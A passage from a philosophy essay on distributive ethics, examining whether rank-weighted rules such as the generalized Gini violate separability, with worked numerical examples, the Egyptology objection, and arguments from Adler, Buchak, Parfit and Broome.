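| 5, 3, 1 (ordinary Gini) | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
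| 6, 3, 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The ratio is always highest when Rick is between Able and Baker. It is then k₁/k₃, which equals k₁/k₂ (the ratio when Rick is above both) multiplied by k₂/k₃ (the ratio when he is below both). Each of these is more than 1, so their product is larger than either. For any falling weights, some trade between Able and Baker therefore has a ratio high enough to fail when Rick is outside the gap between them but low enough to pass when he is inside it. So no choice of falling weights can make the rule separable for three or more people.

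With geometric weights, where each weight is the same multiple of the next, an unaffected person can change the verdict only if they are inside the gap between Able and Baker. Using weights of 4, 2 and 1 in the original case, x beats y by 240 to 238 with Rick at 10 and by 600 to 596 with Rick at 200. The verdict is the same because Able's weight is twice Baker's each time. With Rick at 70, which is inside the gap, y wins by 446 to 440.

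The same reasoning applies to larger populations. If each weight is r times the next, the ratio of Able's weight to Baker's is r raised to the number of steps between them. People below both or above both shift Able and Baker by the same number of places, so they don't change the ratio. Each person between them multiplies it by r. With r = 1.001, neighbours in the order have almost equal weights, but a thousand people between Able and Baker bring the ratio to about 2.7. With a million, it exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰, and the rule would accept almost any loss to Baker for a tiny gain to Able. A geometric rule that looks moderate in a small group can therefore be close to leximin for a country.

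With other weights, people outside the gap can matter too. Suppose Able could go from 50 to 55 while Baker drops from 100 to 91. This trade is an improvement only if Able's weight is more than 1.8 times Baker's. Under weights of 3, 2 and 1, it is an improvement if Rick is at 10, because Able's gain adds 10 and Baker's loss subtracts 9. If Rick is at 200, the trade makes the outcome worse, because the gain adds 15 and the loss subtracts 18. Rick is outside the gap in both cases, below it in the first and above it in the second.

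Under the ordinary Gini, a person's weight, before dividing by a common number, is one plus twice the number of people above her. People below both Able and Baker therefore don't affect the ratio of the worse-off one's weight to the better-off one's. People above both bring that ratio closer to 1, and people between them raise it. The other extended Ginis have the same pattern.

These effects can be large when a whole group is unaffected, though one unaffected person would hardly ever make a difference in a large population. Suppose there are two million people, half of them in a remote place that a policy cannot reach. Among the other million, a quarter are worse off than Able and three quarters are worse off than Baker. If everyone in the remote group is worse off than Able, the ordinary Gini gives Able three times Baker's weight, the same ratio as if we left the remote group out. If they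 are all between Able and Baker, the ratio is 7, and if they are all better off than Baker, it is 1.4. A policy under which Baker loses two units for each unit that Able gains would be an improvement in the first two cases and a mistake in the third.

### Separability within a fixed order

Rick changes the ranking only when he changes places with somebody. As long as he stays between Able and Baker, moving him up or down makes no difference. The generalized Gini therefore satisfies a restricted version of separability, comonotonic separability. The word "comonotonic" means that people's levels follow the same order across the outcomes in question. In the notation used for full separability, the condition is that

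(x, p) is at least as good as (y, p) if and only if (x, q) is at least as good as (y, q),

provided that a single order of people from worst off to best off fits all four lists. People at the same level can go in either order.

The generalized Gini satisfies comonotonic separability because, when the same order fits all four lists, each person has the same weight in all of them. An unaffected person therefore adds the same amount to both scores, as she would in a prioritarian sum. In the original case, moving Rick from 70 to 60 keeps the order of Able, Rick and Baker, so the condition requires the verdict to stay the same. Moving him from 70 to 10 puts him below Able, so the condition no longer applies. Given anonymity, comonotonic separability is equivalent to rank-separability, because we can put the same person in each position across the lists without changing how good the outcomes are.

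As long as people's order by well-being stays the same, the generalized Gini works like a utilitarian sum that gives some people more weight than others. Three people can come in six orders, each with its own assignment of weights, so the weights change when people change places. To evaluate a reform that changes nobody's place, we need to know where the affected people rank, but not how well off anyone else is. Finding those ranks can still take a lot of information, because we have to rank the affected people against everyone in the reference population.

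### The parallel with risk

Decision theorists face the same question about separability when one person chooses between gambles. Suppose Able, Baker and Rick now stand for three equally likely states of the world, and the numbers are how well off the chooser would be in each. Gamble x gives her 50, 100 or 70, and gamble y gives her 54, 90 or 70. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, she multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds the products. The third state contributes the same amount to both gambles, so it can't affect her choice. Leonard Savage named this the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of separability.

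Rank-dependent utility theory, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, rejects that principle. A result's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the gamble's possible results. With weights in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, from the worst result to the best, the chooser prefers y if the third state gives her 70 and x if it gives her 10. The scores are those for Able, Baker and Rick, divided by 6 so that the weights add up to 1.

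The formulas match as well. In the risky case, the function I applies to probabilities instead of population shares, so a result has the weight

I(probability of doing at least as well) − I(probability of doing better).

A convex I makes the chooser cautious, because it gives bad results more weight than their probabilities. The curve that turns well-being into utility corresponds to g. An expected-utility maximizer with a concave curve therefore corresponds to a prioritarian. The generalized Gini corresponds to a theory that Menahem Yaari published in 1987, in which the curve is a straight line and all the caution comes from the weights. The sure-thing principle also holds in a restricted form, for gambles that put the states in the same order from worst to best.

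Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, derives the Gini family differently, from a game in which one player designs a society and an adversary then decides whom the designer will become. An adversary with a free choice always picks the worst-off person, so the designer should follow maximin. Cousins obtains milder rules by restricting the adversary. For example, suppose the adversary must use chances of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and can only choose who gets which. Giving the largest chance to the worst-off person and the smallest to the best-off person hurts the designer most. The designer's expected level is then a generalized Gini score with weights in the ratio 3:2:1. The worst assignment depends on everyone's level, including those of people the choice does not affect, so Rick's level can change which chance Able gets.

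Buchak's moral defence of rank weights draws on the parallel with risk, treating a society as a gamble with an equal chance of being each person in it. But the shared mathematics does not show that separability must hold in both settings or in neither. Only one of a gamble's possible states will occur, while Able, Baker and Rick all actually live their lives. Someone could think that what happens in one state does not affect the value of what happens in another, and still think that how well one person's life goes affects how much benefits to others matter.

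### Why economists gave up separability

Economists had a more technical reason to accept rank weights. Deschamps and Gevers showed that utilitarianism and leximin are the only options left if rankings must be separable and must not depend on the zero or the unit of well-being. The formulas show why this holds for continuous rules.

A separable rule that satisfies continuity, Pareto and anonymity ranks outcomes by the sum of g(w) over everyone's level w. If adding the same number to every level must never change the ranking, g has to be a straight line or an exponential curve, as in the Kolm-Pollak form. But an exponential rule's ranking can change with the unit. With g(w) = −e^(−0.01w), the outcome (4, 36) scores −1.658 and ranks above (16, 20), which scores −1.671. Doubling every level reverses the ranking, since (8, 72) scores −1.410 and (32, 40) scores −1.396. If multiplying every level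 by the same positive number must never change the ranking, g has to be a logarithm or a power of w, as in the Atkinson form, but then the ranking can change when the zero point moves. Only a straight line meets both conditions, and it gives no priority to anyone.

Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, regards separability as the least secure of the axioms that lead to utilitarianism or leximin. The generalized Gini needs only rank-separability, and its ranking of two distributions doesn't change when the zero or the unit of well-being does. Moving the zero adds the same amount to both scores, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same number. Depending on the weights, the rule can be almost utilitarian or almost leximin, and it is continuous whatever the weights.

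The weights also limit how much the better off can lose for the sake of the worse off. Under weights of 3, 2 and 1, an outcome never becomes better when the best-off person loses more than three times what the worst-off person gains. Leximin has no such limit. It satisfies a condition that Sakamoto calls extreme equity, under which narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person is always an improvement if the worse-off person gains anything, however much the other loses. He proves that extreme equity conflicts with continuity, whereas the milder equity conditions he considers do not. So a continuous rule must limit the priority it gives to the worse off, but that priority can still be very strong.

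Sakamoto also shows that, without continuity, the remaining axioms allow a larger family, the generalized leximin rules. These rules divide the positions into blocks, starting from the bottom. They compare the weighted sum for the lowest block first and consider the next block only to break a tie. Putting each position in its own block gives leximin, and putting them all in one block gives the generalized Gini. With four people, for instance, the two lowest positions could form the first block, and any increase in their weighted sum would then take priority over all benefits to the two highest. Separability fails for these rules too whenever a block has three or more positions, because the weights of two people in a block can depend on whether a third is between them.

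The case for rank weights is weaker if well-being has a meaningful zero and unit. We can then choose g to suit the scale, as prioritarians reply to Sakamoto, so separable rules with any degree of priority become available. A zero alone may not be enough for prioritarians, because some lives may fall below it. Sakamoto finds that if multiplying every level by the same positive number must not change the ranking, curved Atkinson-type functions generally violate Pigou-Dalton once negative levels are possible. Suppose g is the square root above zero and its mirror image below, so that −100 becomes −10. Moving one unit from a person at −1 to a person at −100 then lowers the sum of g from −11 to about −11.36, although the transfer helps the worse off. Prioritarians can avoid this by choosing a function that is concave at every level, such as an exponential, and fixing the unit to go with it. If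 we cannot fix a unit in any principled way, continuous priority to the worse off requires giving up separability.

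## The Egyptology objection and the case for separability

The measurement results give economists a reason to drop separability. The best-known reason for keeping it is the Egyptology objection, which holds that a rule is mistaken if facts about remote, unaffected people, such as the ancient Egyptians, can change what it recommends. The objection originally concerned average utilitarianism and the decision to have children, and using it against rank-dependent rules requires a further step.

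### From the Stone Age to ancient Egypt

Tarsney and colleagues trace the objection to McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), a review of a book of essays on obligations to future generations. One of the essays, by L. W. Sumner, repeated a familiar complaint that average utilitarianism favours killing people whose well-being is below average, since each death raises the average among the survivors. McMahan answered with Parfit's suggestion, from an unpublished draft, to average over everyone who ever lives. Killing someone then leaves the number of people unchanged and removes whatever good the rest of her life would have contained, so it normally lowers the average.

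This repair brings the whole past into the calculation. Nobody knows how many people have lived or how well, so McMahan considered averaging only over people about whom we have reliable information. Suppose we can add either 100,000 people at a well-being level of 5 or 1,000 people at 50. If we know only of 10,000 living people, all at 1, adding the smaller group gives the higher average, 5.45 against 4.64. If we then learn about a million people from the recent past, also all at 1, adding the larger group gives the higher average, 1.36 against 1.05. Learning about just 2,821 such people would be enough to reverse the verdict.

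McMahan objected to the average over all lives as a standard, not to the lack of information needed to calculate it. He allowed that an average utilitarian could treat this average as the correct standard and estimate it as well as possible, since every theory that judges acts by their consequences has to rely on estimates. But by that standard, whether someone should have a child now would depend partly on the number and well-being of people in the Stone Age, and McMahan could see no good reason for that. He added in brackets that a comparison between the child and its contemporaries might matter on grounds of equality, but that inequality between people now and people in the remote past hardly seems to.

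Parfit moved the example to Egypt in *Reasons and Persons* (1984; quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On the average view, if the ancient Egyptians had a very high quality of life, having a child today is more likely to be bad, because the child is more likely to lower the average across all lives. But Parfit wrote that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children", which gave the objection its name. McMahan thanks Parfit in his review for his help and mentions his unpublished work on population, so the order of publication does not show who thought of the objection first.

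### From averages to ranks

Both authors were attacking a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. Broome's *Separability of People* (2004), a chapter of *Weighing Lives*, also rejects average utilitarianism for what it implies about adding people. But average utilitarianism is separable when the same people exist in every outcome, so the original objection does not apply to it in those cases. The original objection also does not directly concern the generalized Gini, at least while the population is fixed.

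The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the objection to fixed populations. Suppose two outcomes differ only for people born after 1900. If a rule is not separable, its ranking of the two may depend on how well off people were in ancient Egypt. The unaffected people could also be distant in space, such as people on Mars when the outcomes differ only for people on Earth. The generalized Gini has this feature, since Rick's level reversed its ranking of the outcomes for Able and Baker in the earlier example.

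Under average utilitarianism, a prosperous ancient Egypt counts against having a child, whereas under the ordinary Gini it can reduce the priority of the modern poor over the modern rich. If the million remote people in the previous section's example had lived in ancient Egypt, the findings of an excavation could settle whether to adopt a tax that takes two units from Baker for each unit it gives Able.

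A defender of the ordinary Gini might reply that the Egyptians may make no difference in practice. Life in ancient Egypt was probably hard, and under that rule, people who are worse off than everyone affected do not change the ratios between the affected people's weights. This reply is weak because some people affected by modern policies are very badly off, and presumably some Egyptians lived better than they do. The objection also concerns what the rule would imply if the Egyptians had lived well, and it would be odd if the rule were acceptable only because they didn't.

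### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument against a non-separable rule has three premises:

1. Under the rule, a change in some remote, unaffected person's level can reverse the ranking of two outcomes.
2. That person's level is irrelevant to which of the two outcomes is better.
3. A correct rule does not let irrelevant facts reverse a ranking.

If all three are true, the rule is not correct.

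Remote people can reverse a ranking under the generalized Gini, but not under every non-separable rule. Tarsney and colleagues describe a relational egalitarian view, which penalizes inequality only between people who stand in certain relationships, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. This view is not separable, because the level of an unaffected fellow citizen can change how much inequality an outcome contains. But if we have no such relationship with the ancient Egyptians, the view does not penalize inequality between them and us, so their levels cannot change the ranking of our options.

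The claim that a correct rule ignores irrelevant facts is trivial on only one meaning of "irrelevant". If a fact is irrelevant when it makes no difference to which outcome is better, a correct rule ignores it by definition. But calling the Egyptians' levels irrelevant in this sense denies what a defender of the generalized Gini believes. If a fact is instead irrelevant when it concerns only people whom the choice does not affect, everyone can agree that the Egyptians' levels are irrelevant, but whether a correct rule has to ignore them is an open question.

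So the argument relies on a strong judgement about a case, as many arguments in ethics do, rather than proving separability from premises that both sides already accept. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, finds it "overwhelmingly plausible" that if our options differ only in what happens in the future, unaffected events in the distant past cannot change how those options compare. How much follows from that judgement depends on what it is about.

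### Knowledge and reasons

Parfit's sentence is about research, and research in Egyptology would be a poor use of a prospective parent's time whether or not separability is true, because the evidence is thin and finding more would take a lot of work. An average utilitarian can agree with this and still hold that the Egyptians' well-being affects whether the child's birth would be good. She can say that the parent should rely on a rough guess because a better one would take too much work.

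We can set aside the difficulty of finding out by imagining a complete and reliable record of how well every ancient Egyptian's life went, which anybody can easily consult. If that difficulty were the only problem, the parent should now look up the figures before deciding. This seems about as strange as Parfit's original case, so the difficulty cannot be the main problem. Ignorance doesn't make a fact irrelevant either. We know even less about how people will live in a thousand years than about how the Egyptians lived, but if our choices affect those future people, their well-being matters to what we should do.

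The objection must therefore be that the Egyptians' lives give us no reason to choose one option over the other. Wilkinson accepts that it matters morally whether ancient Egyptians were happy or suffered, and denies only that our present decisions should depend on it. Prioritarianism combines these two ideas, because each Egyptian's life affects how good both outcomes are but not the difference between them.

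However, a fact can matter to a decision without favouring either option. If your neighbour needs a lift to hospital, her need is a reason to drive her. If nobody else in the street has a car, her need weighs more heavily in your decision, though the lack of other cars isn't another need. Unaffected people have a similar role under the generalized Gini. A defender of the rule can accept that Rick gains nothing from either outcome, because his level only changes how much Able's gain counts against Baker's loss.

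The objection must also exclude this indirect role. The Egyptians' levels do not favour either option because neither option is better for them, but it is harder to explain why their levels cannot change the weight of other people's gains and losses. When Parfit's case is convincing, it convinces us that they cannot, but the case alone does not explain why.

### What makes the Egyptians seem irrelevant

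The Egyptians differ from the people next door in several ways. They lived long ago, most of us live far from where they did, we cannot affect them, and we share no institutions with them. Varying these features separately helps show which matter.

The Egyptians' distance from us in time does not explain why they seem irrelevant to our decisions. Tarsney and colleagues imagine an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child while the Egyptians are living on the other side of an ocean that nobody can cross. The Egyptians are her contemporaries, but their prosperity seems no more relevant to her decision than to ours. Some people in the distant past, on the other hand, might be relevant. Wilkinson mentions an ancient Roman general who wanted people to light candles in his tomb long after his death. According to some theories, a person's life goes better if her desires come true, even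 if she never finds out. If so, lighting a candle today could improve the general's life. Our choice would then affect him, and separability does not tell us to ignore the people our choices affect, however long ago they lived.

Distance in space doesn't explain why some people seem irrelevant to our choices either. People in another galaxy seem irrelevant as long as we do not affect them, but few people would think that distance excuses harming them. Being nearby is also not enough to make someone relevant. Tarsney and colleagues ask whether the value of having a child today depends on how many fish there are and how well they fare. They consider this as implausible as the original case, although the fish live on the same planet and at the same time as the child.

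Lack of causal contact comes closer. Wilkinson applies the intuition to events that are causally isolated from our actions and unrelated to them, whether in the distant past or distant galaxies. The Egyptians are not completely isolated from us, since what they did helped shape our world. But we cannot affect them, so they are equally well off whatever we do.

Being unable to affect someone is different from not affecting her. Suppose a health ministry is choosing between two plans for clinics in the capital, neither of which affects a village in the north. The ministry could have helped the village with a third plan, but it has already rejected that plan. If the villagers' well-being is irrelevant to the remaining choice, this must be because the choice does not affect them, which is what separability implies.

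The other cases don't settle whether that explanation is right, because they vary too little in one respect.

| Unaffected people | Alive at the same time as those affected | Within reach | Related to those affected in a way that could matter morally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Egyptians, for a choice today | No | No | No |
| Ancient Egyptians, for an ancient Mesoamerican's choice | Yes | No | No |
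| People on Mars with no ties to Earth | Yes | No | No |
| Fish alive today | Yes | Yes | No |
| Villagers in the same country | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the table, only the villagers have a morally significant relationship with the people affected. For everyone else, we cannot tell whether their levels seem irrelevant because the choice does not affect them or because they have no such relationship. The intuition that levels are irrelevant is much weaker for the villagers. Someone could reasonably think that the priority of poor patients over rich ones in the capital depends partly on how people live in the rest of the country. That may be a mistake, but it isn't absurd in the way that consulting a record of ancient Egyptian lives would be.

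### From remote people to neighbours

Separability requires us to ignore the villagers as well as the Egyptians. Tarsney and colleagues, who use the Egyptology objection themselves, acknowledge that finding it troubling does not commit someone to full separability. They consider the view that it might be wrong to create a person whose life would be slightly good, because it would be much worse than the lives of others in her community. Whether or not this view is plausible, they say, it is not implausible in the same way as making our choices depend on Egyptology. McMahan's remark about contemporaries left room for a similar view.

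Tarsney and colleagues refer readers to Teruji Thomas on how far the intuition supports full separability. Thomas calls separability plausible "at least as a principle of beneficence" in his chapter *Separability in Population Ethics* (2022). Beneficence is about doing good for people, so it is natural to ignore those for whom our options are equally good. But a principle of fairness could still depend on how everyone in a society compares with everyone else. Someone could therefore accept separability for beneficence and reject it for the overall ranking of outcomes.

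Wilkinson's formal version of the principle shows how much ground it covers. It applies to any outcomes A, B and C:

A is at least as good as B if and only if A ⊕ C is at least as good as B ⊕ C.

The symbol ⊕ joins two outcomes into one that contains the morally significant events of both. We can think of A and B as the outcomes of two options and C as something that happened in ancient Egypt, but the principle applies whatever C contains, including the lives of our neighbours. Wilkinson assumes that joining outcomes may change morally insignificant features of an event, such as its exact time and place. A relational egalitarian would object that time and place can determine who belongs to which community, so moving a life from next door to ancient Egypt may change something that matters.

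Someone whose rule uses only people's levels cannot make this objection. Suppose we accept that if Rick lived in ancient Egypt, raising him from 10 to 70 could not reverse the ranking of the outcomes for Able and Baker. If Rick instead lives next door to them, the lists of levels are the same, so the rule must rank the outcomes in the same way, and raising him still cannot reverse the ranking. Any unaffected person could have been remote, so a levels-only rule that ignores every remote unaffected person must ignore every unaffected person. The result of Blackorby and colleagues about ignoring only the dead is closely related, because it also involves moving unaffected people into the past without changing their lifetime levels.

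This means that three claims, each of them attractive, cannot all be true:

- The levels of remote, unaffected people never change which outcome is better.
- The levels of unaffected people nearby sometimes do.
- Which outcome is better depends only on people's levels.

Prioritarians deny that unaffected people nearby make a difference, and relational egalitarians deny that only levels matter. A defender of the generalized Gini who applies it to everyone who ever lives has to reject the claim about remote people and accept that the Egyptians' levels can matter.

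That is a serious drawback, because the claim about remote people seems the most secure of the three. The claim that only levels matter is a useful simplification, but few people would find it obvious if they had to choose between it and the irrelevance of the Egyptians. Still, the objection counts strongly only against a generalized Gini whose reference population covers all of history, and much less against a rule that compares people only within a society. Prioritarians therefore cannot use it to establish full separability without some further reason to ignore unaffected neighbours.

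### Claims across outcomes

In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, Adler (2016) gives an argument for separability that does not depend on distance, so it applies directly to neighbours. He begins with the idea that justice respects the separateness of persons. He takes this to mean that the relative justice of two outcomes depends on how they compare from each person's point of view. If someone is better off in one of the outcomes, she has a claim to that outcome. If she is equally well off in both, she has a null claim, which favours neither.

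This framework supports most of the conditions that prioritarianism meets. The Pareto principle follows because if an outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody, every non-null claim favours it. For anonymity, suppose that two people swap levels and nobody else is affected. Their claims are equally strong and favour opposite outcomes, so the outcomes are equally just. Any rearrangement of levels is a series of such swaps, so it doesn't change how just the outcome is.

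The argument for the Pigou-Dalton principle compares the claims of two people. In the move from (10, 2) to (7, 5), the first person would lose three units and the second would gain three. Adler considers three factors that might affect the strength of their claims: the size of the benefit, the claimant's level and how deserving she is. The benefits are equal, and he assumes for this argument that desert is too. The two people therefore differ only in level, and the worse-off person has the stronger claim because her level is lower.

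The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Adler's argument for separability with the example of Jia, who is better off in outcome y than in outcome x and therefore has a claim to y. If separability is false, the strength of her claim can depend on her starting level, how much she would gain, and how she compares with people whom the choice does not affect. But those people have only null claims, meaning no claim to either outcome, and it is hard to see why their levels should make Jia's claim stronger or weaker.

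Other people's fortunes can affect Jia's life, but this is no reason to count their levels separately, because the effects are already part of her own well-being. Rich neighbours might, for instance, push up her rent or make her feel that she has failed. When we ask whether an unaffected person's level matters in itself, we hold Jia's level fixed, with any such effects included. Adjusting the strength of her claim for them as well would count them twice.

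Adler admits that this defence of separability is "less compelling" than his arguments for the other conditions. One weakness is that it needs a complete list of the factors that can affect a claim. The Pigou-Dalton argument does not need one, because relative position, if added to Adler's list, would also favour the worse-off person and the conclusion would stand. The argument for separability works only if a claimant's position relative to unaffected people does not belong on the list, which is what the two sides disagree about.

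Able is worse off than Baker, so the generalized Gini gives Able the greater weight wherever Rick ranks. A small benefit to Able therefore counts for more than an equal benefit to Baker, and Rick's rank affects only how much more. The argument from equal benefits shows whose claim is stronger, but not by how much. We need to know how much in the original case, because Baker would lose more than Able would gain.

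Pareto does not close this gap. *Separability of Lives* (2004), another chapter of *Weighing Lives*, argues for separability for a constant population from what Broome calls the principle of personal good, which is Pareto stated in terms of well-being. An argument from that principle needs something more to exclude the generalized Gini, which satisfies Pareto for outcomes that are certain.

An opponent of separability can therefore keep Adler's account of what a claim is and add to his account of what makes a claim strong. Rick's null claim means that he has nothing at stake, but facts about him may still affect the strength of Able's claim, just as your neighbour's need can weigh more heavily because the other residents have no car. On Buchak's view, the worse off have priority because they are worse off than others, and Rick is one of those others. If Able is at 50 and nearly everyone else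 is at 90, Buchak can say that Able has a stronger claim to help than he would have if nearly everyone else were at 20.

A prioritarian can accept that justice involves comparisons and still deny that they extend to Rick. Adler quotes Richard Arneson, who pictures distributive justice as ordering a queue for benefits, with desert and well-being affecting each person's place. A place in a queue is relative to the other people in it, but Rick isn't waiting for anything. The opponent then has to explain why people outside the queue should affect the claims of those inside it. If Rick is a fellow citizen, the explanation could be that how well their society treats him is part of what Able can reasonably expect from it. But that can't explain why the generalized Gini would give Able the same weight if Rick had lived in ancient Egypt.

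## Defences of letting unaffected people count

Egalitarians can explain why people outside the queue should matter, because they think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. A choice that leaves Rick just as well off can still change the gaps in well-being between him and Able and Baker, and on this view those gaps partly determine how good the outcome is.

All of Rick's influence in the earlier case comes from the gaps in well-being between people. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the generalized Gini score for three people equals twice their total well-being minus half the sum of the gaps between each pair. Moving from outcome x to outcome y raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90, so the total falls by 6 whatever Rick's level of well-being.

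| Change from x to y | Rick at 70 | Rick at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the total | −12 | −12 |
| Gap between Able and Baker | −14 | −14 |
| Gap between Able and Rick | −4 | +4 |
| Gap between Baker and Rick | −10 | −10 |
| Score | −12 + 14 = +2 | −12 + 10 = −2 |

Able's gain brings him closer to Rick in the first column and takes him further from Rick in the second. An egalitarian would therefore reject the second premise of the Egyptology argument, that an unaffected person's level is irrelevant. Although Rick has nothing at stake, the choice changes two inequalities that involve him.

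This explanation faces what Parfit called the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, an outcome becomes better in one respect when the better off lose and nobody gains. The generalized Gini satisfies Pareto, so it never ranks the resulting outcome higher overall, but many people see nothing good in the loss at all.

### Inequality between strangers

Egalitarians also have to say whether inequality is bad between people who have nothing to do with one another. Parfit tested this with a divided world, whose two halves have no contact and don't know about each other. In one outcome, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. *Utility, Equality and Priority* (2005), a blog post on an article by Parfit, explains that separating the halves rules out envy and the other ways inequality makes people unhappy.

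The unequal outcome has the higher average, 150 against 145. Someone who still prefers the equal outcome may think that inequality is bad even between strangers, or may be a prioritarian who uses −1/w, which gives much more weight to gains at 100 than at 200. Adding 1,000 to every level separates the two reasons. The prioritarian now ranks the unequal outcome, with half at 1,100 and half at 1,200, above everyone at 1,145, while an egalitarian who objects to the gap itself has as much reason to object as before.

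Both halves of Parfit's world are affected, so the case doesn't test separability directly. A direct test would hold one half fixed and let the other choose between two distributions of well-being among its own members. If inequality between the halves matters, the better choice can depend on the well-being of people the choosers have never heard of. This is the Egyptology objection applied to contemporaries instead of the dead.

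According to Arneson (2014), it seems arbitrary to say that inequality is bad only within some region or period. But he also writes that the claim that inequality between people distant from each other in time or space is bad in itself "lacks the ring of plausibility".

### Gaps within a shared society

Defenders of the relational view try to avoid this difficulty by counting only gaps between people who share institutions or deal with one another. They can say that this restriction has nothing to do with time or place as such. Citizens of one state impose its laws on each other, and those laws help determine who ends up badly off. A poor citizen can reasonably ask her fellow citizens why their common rules leave her so far behind them, but she can't ask this of the ancient Egyptians, because she shares no rules with them.

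In a simple version, the value of an outcome is total well-being minus a fixed fraction of the gaps between members of the same society. This version fits most people's reactions to the earlier cases better than prioritarianism or an unrestricted generalized Gini. Its drawback is that two outcomes with the same list of well-being levels can differ in value.

That drawback is more serious than it first appears. Suppose a country has two people at 100 and two at 200, and the rule deducts an eighth of the gap between each pair. The total is 600 and there are four gaps of 100, so the score is 550. If the two richer people secede and everyone's level stays the same, neither new country has any internal gaps, so the score rises to 600. The poor also lose the standing to ask the rich for anything. A relational egalitarian could answer that people who once shared institutions keep their claims on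 one another after a split. But then past dealings count, which makes it much harder to say where the relevant society ends.

Some relational egalitarians care less about gaps in well-being than about whether people can relate to each other as equals. Arneson objects that unequal rank and power are everywhere, as between teacher and student or doctor and patient, and that people don't complain about these inequalities merely because they exist. Even if this objection fails, this kind of relational egalitarianism need not conflict with separability. Buchak points out that we can count the quality of a person's relationships as part of that person's own good. We still have to decide how to combine people's levels of well-being, and a separable rule is one option.

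### Whether valuing equality rules out separability

An egalitarian who objects to gaps in well-being doesn't have to reject separability either. In his 2015 article, Fleurbaey argues that it is possible to value equality and accept separability. The square-root rule can again be read as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. Rick's level has a large effect on that penalty, which is 4.3 in x and 2.3 in y when he is at 70, and 23.5 in x and 20.7 in y when he is at 10. Yet x still ranks higher in both cases. An egalitarian who adopts this ranking can agree that Rick affects how much inequality there is while denying that he affects which outcome is better.

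In his article of the same year, Broome replies that egalitarians and prioritarians cannot always agree, using a case in which a fair coin determines how well off two people are. In prospect G, both end up at 10 or both at 20. In prospect H, one ends up at 10 and the other at 20, and the coin determines which. Each person faces the same chances in G as in H, but only H leads to inequality. Broome argues that an egalitarian must prefer G, whereas a prioritarian must regard the two as equally good. On the square-root rule, for instance, the expected sum is 7.63 for both.

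Broome's result depends on how we extend a ranking of certain outcomes to uncertain ones. Someone could rank certain outcomes by the square-root rule and still prefer G. For each result of the coin toss, she could find the level that would be as good if everyone had it, then average the two levels. In G the levels are 10 and 20, which average 15. In H the level is about 14.57 either way. Her preference for G shows a concfor equality, but her ranking of certain outcomes is still separable.

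Fleurbaey therefore seems right about outcomes without risk, where the Egyptology objection arises. Caring about inequality allows Rick to change the ranking but doesn't require it. Anyone who wants him to count needs a further reason, such as the belief that the generalized Gini uses the right measure of inequality.

### Assessment and weight

Buchak defends letting unaffected people count without treating inequality as bad. She accepts three commitments that she attributes to prioritarians: how good a life is for the person who lives it does not depend on how it ranks against other lives; of two distributions with the same total, the less spread out is better; and only the good of individuals has value in itself. She argues that rank weights satisfy all three.

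Her argument starts from three decisions we have to make to evaluate any whole by its parts: which attributes matter, how to assess each instance of them, and how much weight each instance gets. People can disagree about any of these while agreeing on the rest. Two deans may measure research in the same way but disagree about whether the diversity of a department's staff matters too. Members of an Olympic committee may agree to average a gymnast's marks over four events but disagree about whether a mark should reflect difficulty as well as execution. Two engineers may agree on how strong each link of a chain is, while one thinks the chain is as strong as its average link and the other thinks it is only as strong as its weakest.

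Buchak places the main theories of distribution within this scheme.

| View | What has value | Measure of one person's good | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Each person's good | w | Equal |
| Egalitarianism | Each person's good, and equality | w | Equal |
| Prioritarianism | Each person's good | g(w) | Equal |
| Relative prioritarianism | Each person's good | w | Greater for the worse off |

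If Able is at level 50, his life is exactly as good for him whether Rick is at 10 or 70. Rick's level affects only how much Able's good contributes to the overall good. That contribution depends on a weight, which has meaning only within the whole to which it belongs. Similarly, a link that can bear 50 kilograms has that strength in any chain, but whether it is the weakest depends on the other links.

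The chain also shows how evenness can improve a whole without being valuable in itself. If two chains have the same average strength per link, the one with more even links tends to be stronger, but only because its weakest link is stronger. On Buchak's view, an equal distribution of well-being is better than an unequal one with the same total for the same kind of reason.

A weakest-link rule corresponds to maximin, an extreme case of rank weighting, but rank weights can be milder. Buchak imagines a long jumper whose score is two-thirds of her best jump plus one-third of her second best. Each jump has a fixed length, but its rank among her jumps determines how much it counts.

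These examples show that rank weights make sense, but they don't show which weights are right for well-being. The long jump gives the most weight to the best result, and a social rule modelled on it would favour the best-off. For well-being, Buchak's main reason is that the goodness of a society has a stronger conceptual link to how its worse-off members fare than to how its better-off members do. A chain's strength depends on its weakest link because every link bears the same load and the weakest breaks first. No such mechanism supports Buchak's claim about societies. The claim may capture what many people mean by a good society, but it gives someone who judges a society by its average well-being little reason to change her mind.

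Critics might also say that this is really egalitarianism, because an egalitarian could produce the same ranking by adding a suitable penalty for inequality. Buchak replies that people choose between theories partly by asking what has value. Someone who rejected the ranking because she didn't think inequality was bad in itself may now accept it for a different reason. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help with the Egyptology objection, which concerns the ranking itself.

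### Charges against absolute priority

Buchak also argues that prioritarianism has problems that rank weights avoid. They all arise because prioritarianism separates how good something is for a person from how much it matters morally.

One problem for prioritarianism arises even when only one person exists. Suppose Ann is alone in the world, and going from 100 to 200 would be as good for her as going from 200 to 300. A stranger who cares only about Ann's good would seem to have equally strong reasons to give her either benefit, but prioritarianism implies that the reason to give her the first is stronger. This can lead the stranger to choose against Ann's interests. On a common view of rational choice, Ann should prefer a fair coin flip between 110 and 310, which averages 210, to a certain 200. But a stranger who averages the square roots of the outcomes would choose the certain 200, because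 its root is 14.14 and the flip's average root is 14.05.

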